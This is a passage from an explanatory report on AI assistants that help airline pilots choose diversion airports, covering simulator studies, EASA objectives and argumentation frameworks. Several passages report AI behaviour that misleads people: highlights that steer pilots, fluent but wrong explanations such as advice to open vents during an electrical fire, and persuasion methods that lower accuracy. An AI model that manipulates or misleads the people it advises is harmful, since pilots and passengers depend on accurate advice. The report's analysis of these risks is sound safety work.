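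The evidence that continuous support is safer than recommendations is weaker. Zhang and colleagues tested each version only against the baseline. Applying the same test between versions gives p-values of about 0.30 for recommendations against continuous support and 0.16 for recommendations against the combination. With eight pilots per group, differences that large could easily arise by chance.

Two baseline pilots avoided Hanover only because Berlin was closer (last column), so they avoided the trap without noticing it. The gap between the baseline and recommendations shrinks from five pilots to three if only pilots who gave traffic as a reason are counted. The airline also listed Hanover among its preferred airports if a pilot asked, so the assistant wasn't the only influence favouring Hanover.

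Still, the pattern within the recommendation group fits the theory. Three of its eight pilots set the recommendations aside and worked out options for themselves, and those three included both pilots who thought of traffic.

Hints could also mislead. Berlin and some other airports had slightly wet runways with "medium to good" braking, which the assistant marked in red. Baseline pilots, who saw the same words without the colour, dismissed the problem in a short comment or did not mention it. Many pilots who saw the highlights also judged the braking acceptable but found the red hard to ignore, and one said it had made him look at Hanover. An assistant can therefore steer a pilot towards an airport by colouring the others, even if it doesn't recommend that airport.

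### Decision times

Zhang and colleagues expected continuous support to reduce overreliance at the price of slower decisions. It turned out to be no slower than recommendations.

After the engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided an average of 85 seconds faster than the baseline group (95 per cent interval from 4 seconds slower to 174 seconds faster). The gain was 99 seconds with continuous support (10 to 188) and 119 seconds with both (30 to 208). The three AI versions did not differ significantly from one another.

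In the medical emergency, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone. The confidence interval ran from 6 seconds slower to 170 seconds faster (p = 0.07), so the result is suggestive at best. The baseline group was about as fast as the groups with only recommendations or only continuous support, because most pilots only checked the nearest airport. When Hamburg closed, nobody was in a hurry, and the versions made no measurable difference.

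Pilots were probably faster with the combined version because they had already picked Casablanca as the place to go if something urgent happened. The recommendation then confirmed their plan, whereas pilots who had only the recommendation had to examine it from scratch.

Timing started when the pilot opened the assistant or switched it to emergency mode, so it excluded any planning beforehand. Continuous support has the benefit of moving some of the work to a quieter part of the flight. But the pilots in the simulator knew that something would go wrong within minutes. On an ordinary flight, where nothing is likely to go wrong for hours, pilots might study the hints less carefully and save less time later.

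### What pilots thought and said

Zhang and colleagues sorted transcripts of what pilots said while deciding into patterns of reasoning. After the engine failure, all eight pilots with recommendations started from the recommended airports, while those with continuous support more often generated their own options. In the medical emergency, five of the eight pilots with continuous support used a plan they had prepared, and six of the eight with the combined version used the recommendation to confirm their own idea.

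These counts are less reliable than the choices and decision times, because pilots don't voice every thought and the first author, who had a hypothesis about the outcome, coded most of the transcripts alone. However, the counts are consistent with the decision times, which required no interpretation.

Interruptions weakened the benefit of planning ahead. Pilots dealt with the failed engine for several minutes before they turned to the diversion, and by then the aircraft had moved. In the Hamburg scenario, they had mostly prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing, which did not help when they needed a convenient airport near the destination.

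In interviews, 17 of the 32 pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Some felt that a ready answer removed them from the decision, and others saw questioning the system as part of their job. All the pilots accepted the hints, though seven stressed that the highlights had to make sense. Thirty of the 32 most valued having the information in one place, which even the baseline version offered.

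Seventeen pilots wanted to know what the assistant's numbers covered, such as whether the flight time included the approach or the fuel figure included the final reserve. An explanation of the scoring method wouldn't answer those questions. Far fewer pilots asked how the assistant calculated its results.

Some pilots edited the assistant's criteria to see how the ranking changed. A few relaxed them until their favourite airport ranked first and took this as confirmation. This is weak support for a choice, because the pilot changed the criteria to get that result. One pilot reconsidered his decision when he could not get his airport recommended, which was a better use of the feature.

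The HAIKU project's diversion assistant is built around this kind of exchange. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), it helps a crew find a new destination when weather deteriorates or an airport closes, taking account of runway length, fuel and passengers' connections. The crew stays in charge but negotiates with the AI to find the best solution. The project has run simulations with licensed pilots, but the prototype is at an early stage. The paper evaluates a set of 165 design requirements rather than pilots' decisions, so it doesn't show whether negotiation leads to better diversions. The 2025 trial of LeRAAT had only three pilots, too few to compare forms of advice. For now, the experiment with 32 pilots is the most direct comparison of forms of advice for diversions.

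### A computer that proposes a route first

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to route flights around storms, using one of three system designs. The designs differed in how early the computer proposed a plan.

With the sketching design, pilots drew each route on a map, one navigation point at a time, and the computer calculated fuel and arrival times. With the on-request design, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them. With the automatic design, each case began with a proposed route on the map that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain, and pilots could still use all the other tools.

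| Flight and choice | Sketching (10 pilots) | On request (10 pilots) | Automatic (10 pilots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland area to Chicago area: took the computer's route close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet: took a southern route into headwinds | 4 | 1 at most | 0 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio: took the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans: took the shorter northern route | 5 | 5 | 7 |

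On the first flight, all the pilots went north of the storm. Those who sketched had to decide where to turn back towards the destination, so they zoomed in and saw how close an early turn came to the forecast storm. Several then asked what would happen if the forecast was wrong, and six of the ten chose a route farther north. Most of the others looked at the computer's route on the national map, saw that it cleared the storm and accepted it. The difference in routes was statistically significant, but every route was acceptable. In this case, drawing the route made pilots consider uncertainty that the others overlooked.

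The computer did better on the second flight. Four of the ten pilots who sketched went south, where the storm looked smaller, and used about 3 per cent more fuel and eight more minutes than they would have on the northern route. Three of the ten had never looked at the winds. Leaving pilots to find a route themselves therefore has drawbacks too, even when the result is safe.

On the third flight, the computer's automatic proposal was poor. It treated the forecast as certain and sent the aircraft on an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms in Texas that could grow and merge. A western route was better, and the computer would propose it if the pilot allowed light turbulence and rain. Four of the ten pilots in the automatic group took the eastern route, compared with one of the ten who sketched.

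These pilots generally considered alternatives to the proposal. Nine of the ten in the automatic group worked out routes on more than one side of the weather, more than in either of the other groups. Several reached the wrong answer in the same way. They looked at the eastern proposal, created a western alternative, and rejected the alternative only because it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes near its end. With no other alternative in mind, they went back to the computer's route without examining it as closely. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred to go west.

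Layton and colleagues therefore considered "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. The early proposal had become the default, so pilots kept it whenever they found a fault in an alternative. The one sketcher who chose the route between the two storms made a related mistake. He picked each point by its distance from the nearest storm and never compared the complete routes. He too later said the western route was better. Another sketcher went east around all the weather, which used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route.

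*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, says that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one. A one-sided exact test gives a p-value of about 0.15, so the numbers alone don't establish that the design's automatic proposal caused the difference. The transcripts strengthen the case because they show how the proposal influenced the pilots' reasoning.

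The researchers also repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. Drawing on both experiments, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) concluded in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* that an early suggestion can affect how people assess the situation and judge the alternatives. This can undermine the usual safeguard of leaving the final decision to a person. That person is supposed to compensate for the computer's limitations, but the computer's proposal may already have shaped how they see the situation.

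### Describing the ice or commanding a response

In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) studied ice on an aircraft approaching to land, a more urgent problem than route planning.

Pilots find it hard to judge what ice is doing to their aircraft. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, explain that conventional sensors detect ice rather than its effect on performance and control. Before a 1994 icing accident near Roselawn, Indiana, the flight data recorder was storing 96 measurements, many of them relevant, but none of this information helped the crew. The right response can also depend on where the ice is. If iced wings stall, the pilot should lower the nose, but if an iced tailplane stalls, the pilot should generally raise the nose and retract the flaps.

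A status display shows the pilot the condition, such as ice on the tailplane. A command display shows what action to take, such as retracting the flaps, without giving the reason. Sarter and Schroeder divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine, one with a status display, one with a command display and one with neither. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches with ice. The experimenters varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the pilot knew the type of icing, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

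Both displays helped when their information was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, pilots with either display did worse than pilots without one. The harm was especially large with command displays and when the icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

The likely reason is that a status display gives the pilot something to compare with the aircraft's behaviour. If it shows ice on the wings but the control column moves in a way that suggests ice on the tail, the pilot has reason to doubt the display. A command to lower the nose doesn't describe the icing, so the pilot can't make that comparison. Pilots may not know what to look for when the type of icing is unfamiliar, which would explain why a wrong display did more harm in those cases.

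Perfect reliability is a stricter condition than a designer needs, though. Suppose a command display brings an extra benefit *g* over a status display when it is right and does extra harm *h* when it is wrong. If it is right with probability *p*, the command is better on average when

p × g > (1 − p) × h

If the extra harm from a wrong command is nine times the extra good from a right one, the aid has to be right more than 90 per cent of the time. If the harm is 99 times the good, the threshold is 99 per cent. Where a wrong command can cause a crash and a right one saves only a second or two, the threshold is so close to 100 per cent that Sarter and Schroeder's advice holds in practice.

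### Getting the benefit of advice without the bias

All three experiments suggest ways to help pilots keep thinking for themselves. Most have not been tested with pilots, and any estimate of how much time they would take has to come from experiments that measured something else.

The evidence is strongest for hints during normal flight. They added no measurable time in the emergencies Zhang studied, and pilots who had them before seeing a recommendation were the fastest group after the engine failure and in the medical emergency. But hints take up pilots' attention in cruise. They can also give false reassurance, since some pilots took the absence of highlights as confirmation of their choice. An airport with no highlights may still have problems that are missing from the assistant's data, which did not include Hanover's traffic. Zhang and colleagues describe a tool for pathologists that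 partly avoids this problem. It marks suspicious areas of a tissue image with a deliberately low threshold, so an image with no tumour in the marked areas is probably clear. A cockpit assistant could use a similarly low threshold to mark minor problems, but pilots would then see many more highlights like the red ones for braking.

Another approach is to ask for the pilot's choice before showing the recommendation. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing because it makes people think before they see the answer. One captain in Zhang's study compared it to crew resource management. He said that if he names his preferred airport first, his first officer will tend to agree, so he keeps the question open and lets the first officer speak.

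Pilots in the baseline group took about 85 seconds longer than those in the recommendation group after the engine failure, but not in the medical emergency. Asking pilots for their own choice first might therefore add a minute or two to a complicated decision and very little to an obvious one. That delay is acceptable in cruise, though at eight miles a minute the aircraft covers about 11 miles in 85 seconds. The assistant could reduce the delay by showing its table of facts immediately and withholding only the ranking. A pilot who has announced a choice may defend it, so the method could replace a bias towards the computer's answer with one towards the pilot's own.

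A simpler form of cognitive forcing holds the recommendation back for a fixed time. During a 30-second delay the aircraft flies about four miles, and the pilot has to wait even after reaching a decision. The pilot also may not use the time to think. Zhang and colleagues report that studies have found cognitive forcing effective but unpopular with users, and that it leaves people without support while they form their own view. Most research on recommendation-based aids has used simple tasks and people without expert training, so the size of the benefit for pilots is unknown.

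Layton and colleagues proposed showing the best route of each kind, such as one north and one south of a storm. A pilot would have to look at the weather to choose between them and might then notice that the forecast was uncertain. They also warned that pilots could fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one. Zhang's results support this warning, since six of eight pilots still chose Hanover when the assistant marked up to three airports. Showing several options probably helps only if they rest on different assumptions. When three airports are all ranked without traffic data, the same information is missing for each.

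No experiment here measured how long it takes to compare such options. In the medical emergency, when time was short, pilots tended to check only the first airport on the list, which suggests that comparison time may not matter much in such cases. Showing more options would then add little time, but it would not lead pilots to consider more of them either.

Layton and colleagues also suggested that the computer warn about, or withhold, any route that passes too close to a developing storm. A quick check would not delay the pilot. It would have caught the eastern route to San Antonio, but designers can write such rules only for dangers they anticipate.

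### When a command is the better form

Each of these remedies requires time to reason, and in a possible mid-air collision the pilot has almost none. TCAS is designed for a pilot who responds within about five seconds, far less than the minute or more that separated the groups in Zhang's experiment. The systems in the two aircraft also coordinate their commands, so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. Without those commands, two crews who each worked out a sensible manoeuvre from a traffic display could both decide to climb.

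A command makes sense in collision avoidance because the pilot has few options, the system has measurements the pilot lacks, and delay is itself dangerous. The problem is also well defined, so testing can establish the system's reliability more easily than that of an assistant choosing among airports.

Other emergencies call for something in between. HAIKU is developing an assistant for a single pilot who has been startled by a sudden event, which disrupts thinking for about 20 seconds. The assistant directs the pilot to the instruments needed to resolve the emergency, and the pilot remains in charge throughout. It doesn't tell the pilot what action to take, so a wrong instruction would waste seconds but would not by itself move the aircraft.

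Bragg and colleagues planned an icing system that would go beyond giving advice. If ice seriously reduced performance, the system would limit the aircraft to manoeuvres it could still fly safely and notify the pilot. The pilot would not have to carry out a command in time, but would depend on the system having assessed the ice correctly.

In a diversion, a direct instruction is easiest to justify when only one option is feasible. If an aircraft has lost all engine power and can glide to only one runway, a table of alternatives doesn't help the crew. One pilot in Zhang's study wanted an assistant to recognise when an emergency was serious enough to justify landing outside a normal limit. Another wanted it to consider only facts such as wind and fuel, and let the pilots weigh the airline's wishes and the crew's familiarity with an airport.

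## How pilot and AI argue about a decision

During a diversion there is usually time for at least one objection, unlike in a mid-air conflict, where there is no time to question a command. An objection can help because the pilot or the assistant may know something the other has missed. Airline crews already argue with each other for this reason, and some have crashed because a crew member objected too weakly.

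### How crews learn to challenge each other

In December 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The first officer and the flight engineer mentioned the fuel several times, but neither told the captain plainly that they had to land. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended training captains to involve their crews and other crew members to be more assertive. United started one of the first crew resource management programmes soon afterwards.

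Such courses teach junior pilots to object more forcefully in steps. One scheme, PACE, stands for probe, alert, challenge and emergency. If the captain picks an airport with a wet runway, the first officer might probe by asking whether the captain has seen the braking report. If that doesn't work, the first officer alerts the captain that the aircraft may not stop. The first officer then challenges the captain by saying that the plan has to change, preferably suggesting an alternative such as a longer runway nearby. In the emergency step, the first officer takes control, but only if the danger is immediate and the captain carries on regardless. The scheme goes beyond questions because a captain can answer one without noticing that it was an objection.

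In 1994 the NTSB reviewed 37 major accidents to US airliners between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. In 31 of them, crew members had failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's error. The captain was flying in more than 80 per cent of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually share the flying about equally. This fits the idea that first officers find it harder to correct captains than captains do to correct first officers, but captains may also take the controls more often when conditions are bad. The review didn't count flights on which somebody stayed silent and no accident followed, so it can't be used to work out how much weak challenges raise the risk.

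Career concerns and deference to the captain don't keep an AI assistant from speaking up, but it may stay silent because it lacks a piece of data or because its designers set the threshold for speaking too high. A captain may also find it easier to dismiss a machine than a colleague.

### EASA's four objectives as one exchange

Objectives HF-05 to HF-08 in Issue 02 describe what EASA expects of an assistant that disagrees with the pilot. Suppose a crew with a sick passenger chooses Airport A from the earlier ranking example because it is the quickest to reach. Its 7,000-foot runway is long enough when dry but too short in the worst wet case. An assistant that met the objectives might handle the disagreement like this:

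1. It works out what will happen if the crew continues to A and finds that the aircraft may not stop on the runway. HF-05 covers this in complex but normal operations, and HF-07 covers it when time is short.
2. It proposes Airport B and states what the change would cost in minutes and miles (HF-05 and HF-08).
3. It supports the proposal with a reason, which is that the last report from A described a wet runway (HF-08).
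4. The pilot rejects the proposal because a newer report shows that the runway is dry. The assistant has to process this answer (the corollaries to HF-05 and HF-06).
5. The assistant looks up the newer report. If the report is sound, the assistant withdraws its objection. If the report is for a different runway, the assistant points this out and the pilot decides.

The fifth step is an interpretation, because EASA asks that the system "process and act upon" a rejection, which could mean dropping the proposal, improving it or arguing for it again. None of the four objectives limits how often the assistant may return to a point the pilot has rejected.

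Objective HF-05 requires the assistant to deal with a rejection, but only HF-06, which covers abnormal operations, requires it to deal with the pilot's arguments. EASA's open-ended list of abnormal conditions includes extreme weather, system failures and strikes, but not medical emergencies. The guidance on HF-06 says little about arguments. It mostly concerns an AI that diagnoses its own faults, such as one that issues clearances by radio and must detect that its transmitter has failed.

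A manufacturer could meet HF-05 with very little dialogue. EASA writes that presenting the system's reasoning to the user "can be interpreted as argumentation", so a list of reasons beside a button marked "reject" might be enough. A later table in Issue 02 even restates the objective without the words "through argumentation". Such an assistant could give reasons, but the pilot would have no way to tell it that the runway had dried.

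Under HF-07, the assistant should detect poor decisions in time-critical situations. EASA says that a decision can be judged only by the information the person had. A pilot who chose A without seeing the braking report has therefore not decided badly, and the assistant only needs to show the report. An argument is more useful if the pilot has seen the report and still holds on to A. EASA describes this as cognitive tunnelling, in which stress fixes a person's attention on one solution. To recognise a time-critical situation, EASA suggests looking at the phase of flight, how fast the pilot operates the systems, and stress in the pilot's voice. These signs can show that the pilot is hurried, but the decision may well be right.

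HF-08 allows the pilot and the assistant to develop a solution together, or to work separately and then compare results. Working separately first is a form of cognitive forcing, so it protects the pilot's own reasoning but takes longer.

### What a useful reason contains

Under Objective EXP-12, an explanation is relevant if the person receiving it can use it to judge whether the decision or action is appropriate. EASA lists six kinds of information that might help them judge this. The table applies them to the assistant's objection to Airport A, using invented details.

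| Kind of information | In the runway example | What the pilot can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Stop on the runway with some margin | See whether the assistant is pursuing the crew's goal |
| Context of training | The braking model learned from few landings in standing water | Trust the estimate less in heavy rain |
| Usual way of reasoning | Poor braking doubles the stopping distance to about 10,400 feet | Repeat the calculation with the aircraft's own performance data |
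| Elements of the situation | Approach speed, a 10-knot headwind and rain at A | Notice that the wind has changed |
| Strategy | B takes longer to reach but has a longer runway | Decide whether the passenger can wait |
| Sources | A runway report issued 50 minutes ago | Look for a newer one |

In this case the last row is the most valuable, because the pilot needs to know how old the assistant's report is to answer "the runway is wet" with a newer one. EASA gives a similar example from today's cockpits, where two pilots may get the weather from different sources and need to find that out. An explanation with all six items would be too long for most emergencies, so the designer has to choose which to include.

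In objective EXP-17, EASA asks the manufacturer to ensure that explanations are valid but doesn't say how to demonstrate this. Doing so is fairly easy for a planner that adds up weighted scores, because the explanation can be the calculation itself. A language model's explanation is more text from the same model, and it need not match whatever produced the recommendation. In AeroCopilotBench, models gave sensible-sounding reasons for opening the vents during an electrical fire. A pilot may refute such a reason without addressing the actual cause of the bad advice.

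### Arguments and attacks

Software that argues needs a rule for deciding which arguments survive. Phan Minh Dung, a computer scientist, published an influential one in 1995. His framework ignores what the arguments say and records only which argument attacks which. The disagreement over Airport A has three arguments:

- *a*: divert to A, the quickest.
- *b*: A's wet runway is too short. This attacks *a*.
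- *c*: a newer report shows that the runway is dry. This attacks *b*.

In Dung's terms, a set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. Let F(S) be all the arguments that a set S defends. The cautious way to find the winners is to start with the empty set and apply F until nothing changes:

F(∅) = {c}

F({c}) = {a, c}

F({a, c}) = {a, c}

Nothing attacks *c*, so it joins the set first. Only *b* attacks *a*, and *c* attacks *b*, so *a* joins next. Argument *b* cannot join because no argument attacks *c* in its defence. The final set therefore contains *a* and *c*, and the crew can go to A.

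Now suppose the newer report describes A's other runway, so *c* is false. The assistant adds this as argument *d*, which attacks *c*. The calculation then gives F(∅) = {d} and F({d}) = {b, d}, with no further change. The wet-runway objection, *b*, is accepted again, and *a* is defeated. Removing *c* would have the same effect on *a* and *b*.

If two equally recent reports contradict each other, *b* and *c* attack each other. Every argument now has an attacker, so F(∅) is empty and the cautious method accepts nothing. The two defensible positions are *a* with *c*, and *b* alone. The crew needs another fact to choose between them, and could ask the tower how well the last aircraft braked.

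The framework makes it easy to trace why a conclusion changed, but it accepts *c* because nobody has attacked it, whether or not *c* is true. If neither the pilot nor the assistant checks which runway the report describes, the method still selects A. It also treats arguments as all or nothing. If the newer report has an 80 per cent chance of being right, *c* defeats *b* completely, despite the one-in-five chance that the runway is wet. Later versions of the theory add weights and probabilities, which somebody has to supply.

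When *a* survives, no objection to A remains, but whether A is better than B still depends on how the crew weighs a quick arrival against a longer runway.

### Arguing without authority

EASA lists negotiation and argumentation among the abilities of a collaborative system (Level 2B), and says that communication is "not a paramount capability" for the cooperation found at Level 2A. But an assistant doesn't need any authority to argue. A diversion adviser could object to one airport, defend another, and give way when the pilot produces a newer report, all without being able to change the route. Since the pilot makes every decision, this adviser would count as Level 1B (human assistance). In describing that level, EASA mentions an assistant that proposes a diversion, and it allows that the decision may require "some agreement on the solution method".

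A system can also have the authority to act without being able to argue with the pilot. Emergency Autoland chooses where to land when the pilot is incapacitated, and Boeing's auto-taxi system transmits a readback without a pilot's approval. A designer can therefore add either the authority to act or the ability to hold a dialogue without adding the other.

EASA wrote HF-05 to HF-08 for Level 2B, so a Level 1B adviser has to meet the objectives on explanations, but apparently not the ones that require it to deal with a rejection or a counterargument. It could comply by giving excellent reasons without responding to anything the pilot says back. It would make more sense to apply HF-05 to HF-08 to any system that argues, whatever its level.

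A persuasive assistant arguably does have authority in practice. If pilots gave in whenever it argued, their right to refuse would hardly matter. EASA's definition doesn't count this as authority, because the assistant still needs the pilot's approval. But a regulator that looked only at formal authority would miss much of the assistant's influence on where aircraft land.

### NASA's trials of a diversion planner

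NASA's Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner builds on the Emergency Landing Planner but is used on the ground by an operator who looks after several aircraft with reduced crews. Two trials tested parts of an argument between a person and the planner. In both, participants worked at a ground station and were not flying.

Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, studied how pilots respond to reasons. Twelve airline pilots, all but one with more than 10,000 flight hours, played the ground operator. Each worked through six scenarios and had to find a landing place for six aircraft in each, which makes 432 diversions in all. The planner always recommended an airport and runway, but how much it explained varied:

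- At the lowest level it gave only the recommendation and basic facts such as the runway length and the distance.
- At the middle level it added a probability, for instance a 55 per cent chance of completing the approach and landing.
- At the highest level it also gave reasons, organised by phase of flight.

The levels differed in how much the planner explained, but pilots could look up the underlying data at every level. The best option had a success probability of at least 0.8 for half the aircraft and between 0.4 and 0.65 for the other half.

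Pilots trusted the planner more, and agreed more with its recommendations, when it explained more. They checked the airport weather and approach charts and looked at other airports more often when the planner explained less and when the risk was high. Sadler and colleagues conclude that transparency helps people rely on automated recommendations.

That conclusion holds only for good recommendations. The planner always offered the best option its algorithm could find, so a pilot who checked less and agreed more lost nothing. The same behaviour would be dangerous if the planner were wrong. The trial can't show whether the reasons would have helped pilots notice a mistake or discouraged them from looking for one. Sadler and colleagues describe the goal as calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. To measure calibrated trust, a trial needs to include some recommendations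 that pilots should reject.

In the second trial, which Brandt, Lachter and colleagues describe in *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, operators could see the weight the planner gave to each criterion and change it if they disagreed. In one example, a passenger was ill and the planner ranked Cheyenne first because a trauma centre was three nautical miles from the airport. Denver was closer to the aircraft, but its trauma centre was farther from the runway. An operator who cared more about arrival time could raise that weight and run the planner again.

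Four dispatchers and two airline pilots each worked one 50-minute scenario with these features and one without. They rated their confidence in their own diversions at 7.8 out of 9 with the features and 6.3 without, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). Ratings of the planner's recommendations also rose, from 5.3 to 6.7, but with six people that could easily be chance (p = 0.12). All six preferred the version with the features. These ratings don't show that the diversions improved, since people can become more confident in a bad choice.

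Brandt and colleagues say the weights let the operator "negotiate" with the system, but that overstates what the planner can do. It accepts any weights and recalculates, but has no way to challenge a weight, such as one that is too low for runway length, or to request a reason for a change. It can influence the operator only by showing a new ranking. Like a few of the pilots in Zhang's experiment, an operator can keep adjusting until the ranking matches their preference.

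### Deliberation outside the cockpit

Experiments with a fuller exchange of reasons come from other fields and did not involve pilots. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma et al., 2025), people predicted graduate admissions outcomes with an assistant built on a language model. The person and the assistant compared their assessments of each aspect of an application, discussed the differences, and could both revise their assessments. These people relied on the assistant more appropriately and made better predictions than people whose assistant only explained its prediction. The method resembles what EASA asks for in HF-08. But a pilot's situation can change during the discussion, and the pilot has to fly the aircraft at the same time.

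In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about a story they could not read, while two language models that had read it argued for opposite answers. People answered correctly 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without any help. A cockpit assistant could similarly make the best case for each option. But the result depends on the opposing model pointing out false claims, and if both cases relied on the same outdated runway report, neither would reveal the problem.

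### When a persuasive assistant is wrong

The main objection to an assistant that argues is that it may persuade the pilot when it is wrong. A language model can produce a fluent argument for choosing almost any airport in seconds, while a busy pilot needs time to think of a reply. EASA recognises part of this danger in objective HF-15, where it warns that "human-like" conversation can give users too much confidence in what a system can do and asks that the system provide information about its limits.

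A small calculation shows why fluency matters. The odds that a recommendation is right, once the pilot has heard a convincing argument for it, are

odds after = odds before × P(convincing | right) / P(convincing | wrong)

Suppose an assistant's recommendations are right 90 per cent of the time, and it can argue convincingly for 95 per cent of the right ones. If it can also argue convincingly for 20 per cent of the wrong ones, a recommendation backed by a convincing argument has a nearly 98 per cent chance of being right. If it can do so for 90 per cent of the wrong ones, that chance is only about 90.5 per cent. In the second case, the pilot learns almost nothing from a convincing argument but will probably feel much surer of the recommendation.

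In a review of earlier research, Zhang and colleagues report that an AI's explanations tend to produce blind trust, even among experts in the field. For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge product reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues also cite research in which explanations reduced overreliance, but only under conditions that may be rare in real work. None of this evidence comes from a cockpit, and most participants in such research were not experts working on their own tasks.

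Research on political persuasion is less closely related to flying, but it tests conversation directly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments in which 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A decision to divert differs from a political issue because the pilot can check many of the assistant's claims and will soon find out whether, for example, the runway was wet. Pilots also train to question each other. Still, the result is a reason not to choose a cockpit assistant by how often pilots agree with it or how much they like its explanations.

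EASA's objective ET-02 requires that a system carry "no risk" of creating overreliance or manipulating the user's behaviour. If this is taken literally, no assistant that argues could comply, because any argument that can change a pilot's mind can change it for the worse. A manufacturer can only try to make it less likely that a bad argument will persuade the pilot.

### Four safeguards

Letting the pilot check the source is probably the most useful safeguard, because a false claim about a runway is harder to defend once the report is on the screen. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, software marked which of the debaters' quotations came from the story. A cockpit assistant could link each claim to the report behind it and show the report's time and the runway it describes. This doesn't help if the report is wrong. Pilots also might not look. In Sadler's trial, they could open the weather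 and the charts at any time, but did so less often when the planner gave fuller explanations. It may be safer for the assistant to include the report's time in its objection ("wet 50 minutes ago") than to leave it behind a link.

Another safeguard is to state how uncertain the advice is. In objective EXP-04, EASA asks for an indication of confidence based on measurement, and Zhang and colleagues report that showing confidence has repeatedly helped people rely on AI appropriately, provided the numbers are well calibrated. Pilots also need to know what the number measures. When NASA's planner gave a 55 per cent chance of success, this was the chance of landing at the first attempt rather than having to go around, not the chance that the recommendation was the best one. Even when the recommended airport is almost certainly the best of several bad options, a pilot who reads 55 per cent as doubt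 about the advice might reject it for a worse one.

Designers can also limit how often the assistant repeats an argument. In Dung's framework a second copy of *b* changes nothing, because *c* attacks the copy as well. People, however, may give in to an argument simply because they have heard it several times. A rule based on the framework would let the assistant reopen a rejected point only with a new argument. The assistant could not repeat "the runway is wet", but it could say "the runway is short even when dry", because the newer report doesn't answer that argument.

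Such a limit conflicts with what crews learn from accidents, since PACE tells the first officer to press harder when the captain doesn't respond. An assistant that warned only once about fuel near Portland would have been little use. The rule can allow for this if a change in the situation counts as new information. Each minute of circling left less fuel, so under the rule an assistant could have warned again, giving the number of minutes remaining. The assistant should also repeat an objection to a pilot who never responded, as opposed to one who heard and answered it.

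Finally, the crew needs to know who decides when the pilot and the AI still disagree. Pilots seem to want to make that decision themselves. In debriefings after a NASA experiment on automated air traffic management, Ligda, Johnson and colleagues found that pilots were comfortable reviewing the automation's solutions to traffic conflicts and modifying them before execution. They were less comfortable when no pilot or controller reviewed the solutions. This suggests that pilots would accept a system that lets them review its solutions, but it doesn't show that their reviews catch errors.

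The final say doesn't protect pilots from a bad plan that the assistant has already persuaded them to accept, but it does prevent a stalemate. If a Level 1B adviser is still warning against the crew's choice of Airport A when the aircraft has to turn, the crew flies to A and the adviser can only keep its warning on the display. At Level 2B the AI has some authority of its own, so the manufacturer has to decide in advance, for each task, whose decision applies when time runs out.

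## How assistance adds to or reduces cognitive load

An AI assistant can add to a pilot's cognitive load, the demand that tasks place on limited attention and working memory. For example, a pilot who argues with an assistant about a wet runway has to listen, find the latest report and answer while keeping track of the flight. An assistant can also reduce the load by doing some of the pilot's work. Whether the pilot benefits overall depends on how much supervision the assistant needs, and when.

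### The limits of attention

Working memory holds the information a person is using at the moment. Most people can keep only about four unrelated items in it, and they lose them within seconds unless they rehearse them. A pilot who is remembering a new heading, an altitude and a radio frequency has little room left for the fuel figures of two airports. Experience lets pilots hold more, because a pilot who knows an arrival route well can remember it as one item instead of a string of headings and altitudes.

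Two tasks interfere more when they use the same sense. Wickens explained this with multiple resource theory, which treats seeing and hearing as partly separate capacities. A pilot can usually watch the airspeed while listening to a controller, but can't follow the controller and a talking assistant at once. Moving the assistant's message to a screen avoids this conflict, unless the pilot is flying by hand and has to keep looking at the instruments.

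Attentional tunnelling, which EASA calls cognitive tunnelling, is another limit. The captain near Portland kept working on the landing gear while the fuel ran out. An assistant could break this fixation by pointing out the low fuel, but a long exchange with the assistant could also absorb the pilot's attention.

Sudden events disrupt attention in another way. In *FOCUS*, Duchevet, Vo and colleagues distinguish startle, a reflex to an abrupt and intense stimulus such as a lightning strike, from surprise, which arises when events don't match expectations. The two often occur together in a cockpit. In *Startle and Surprise Effect Management*, Masson (2026) writes that pilots' reactions range from freezing to overreacting at the controls, and that startle and surprise have contributed to many loss-of-control accidents.

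Too little load is also a problem. A pilot with nothing to do for an hour may stop paying attention and react slowly when something changes. Automation makes this more likely because it often leaves pilots watching a task they used to perform. Designers therefore shouldn't aim for the lowest possible load.

### Stress, fatigue and situation awareness

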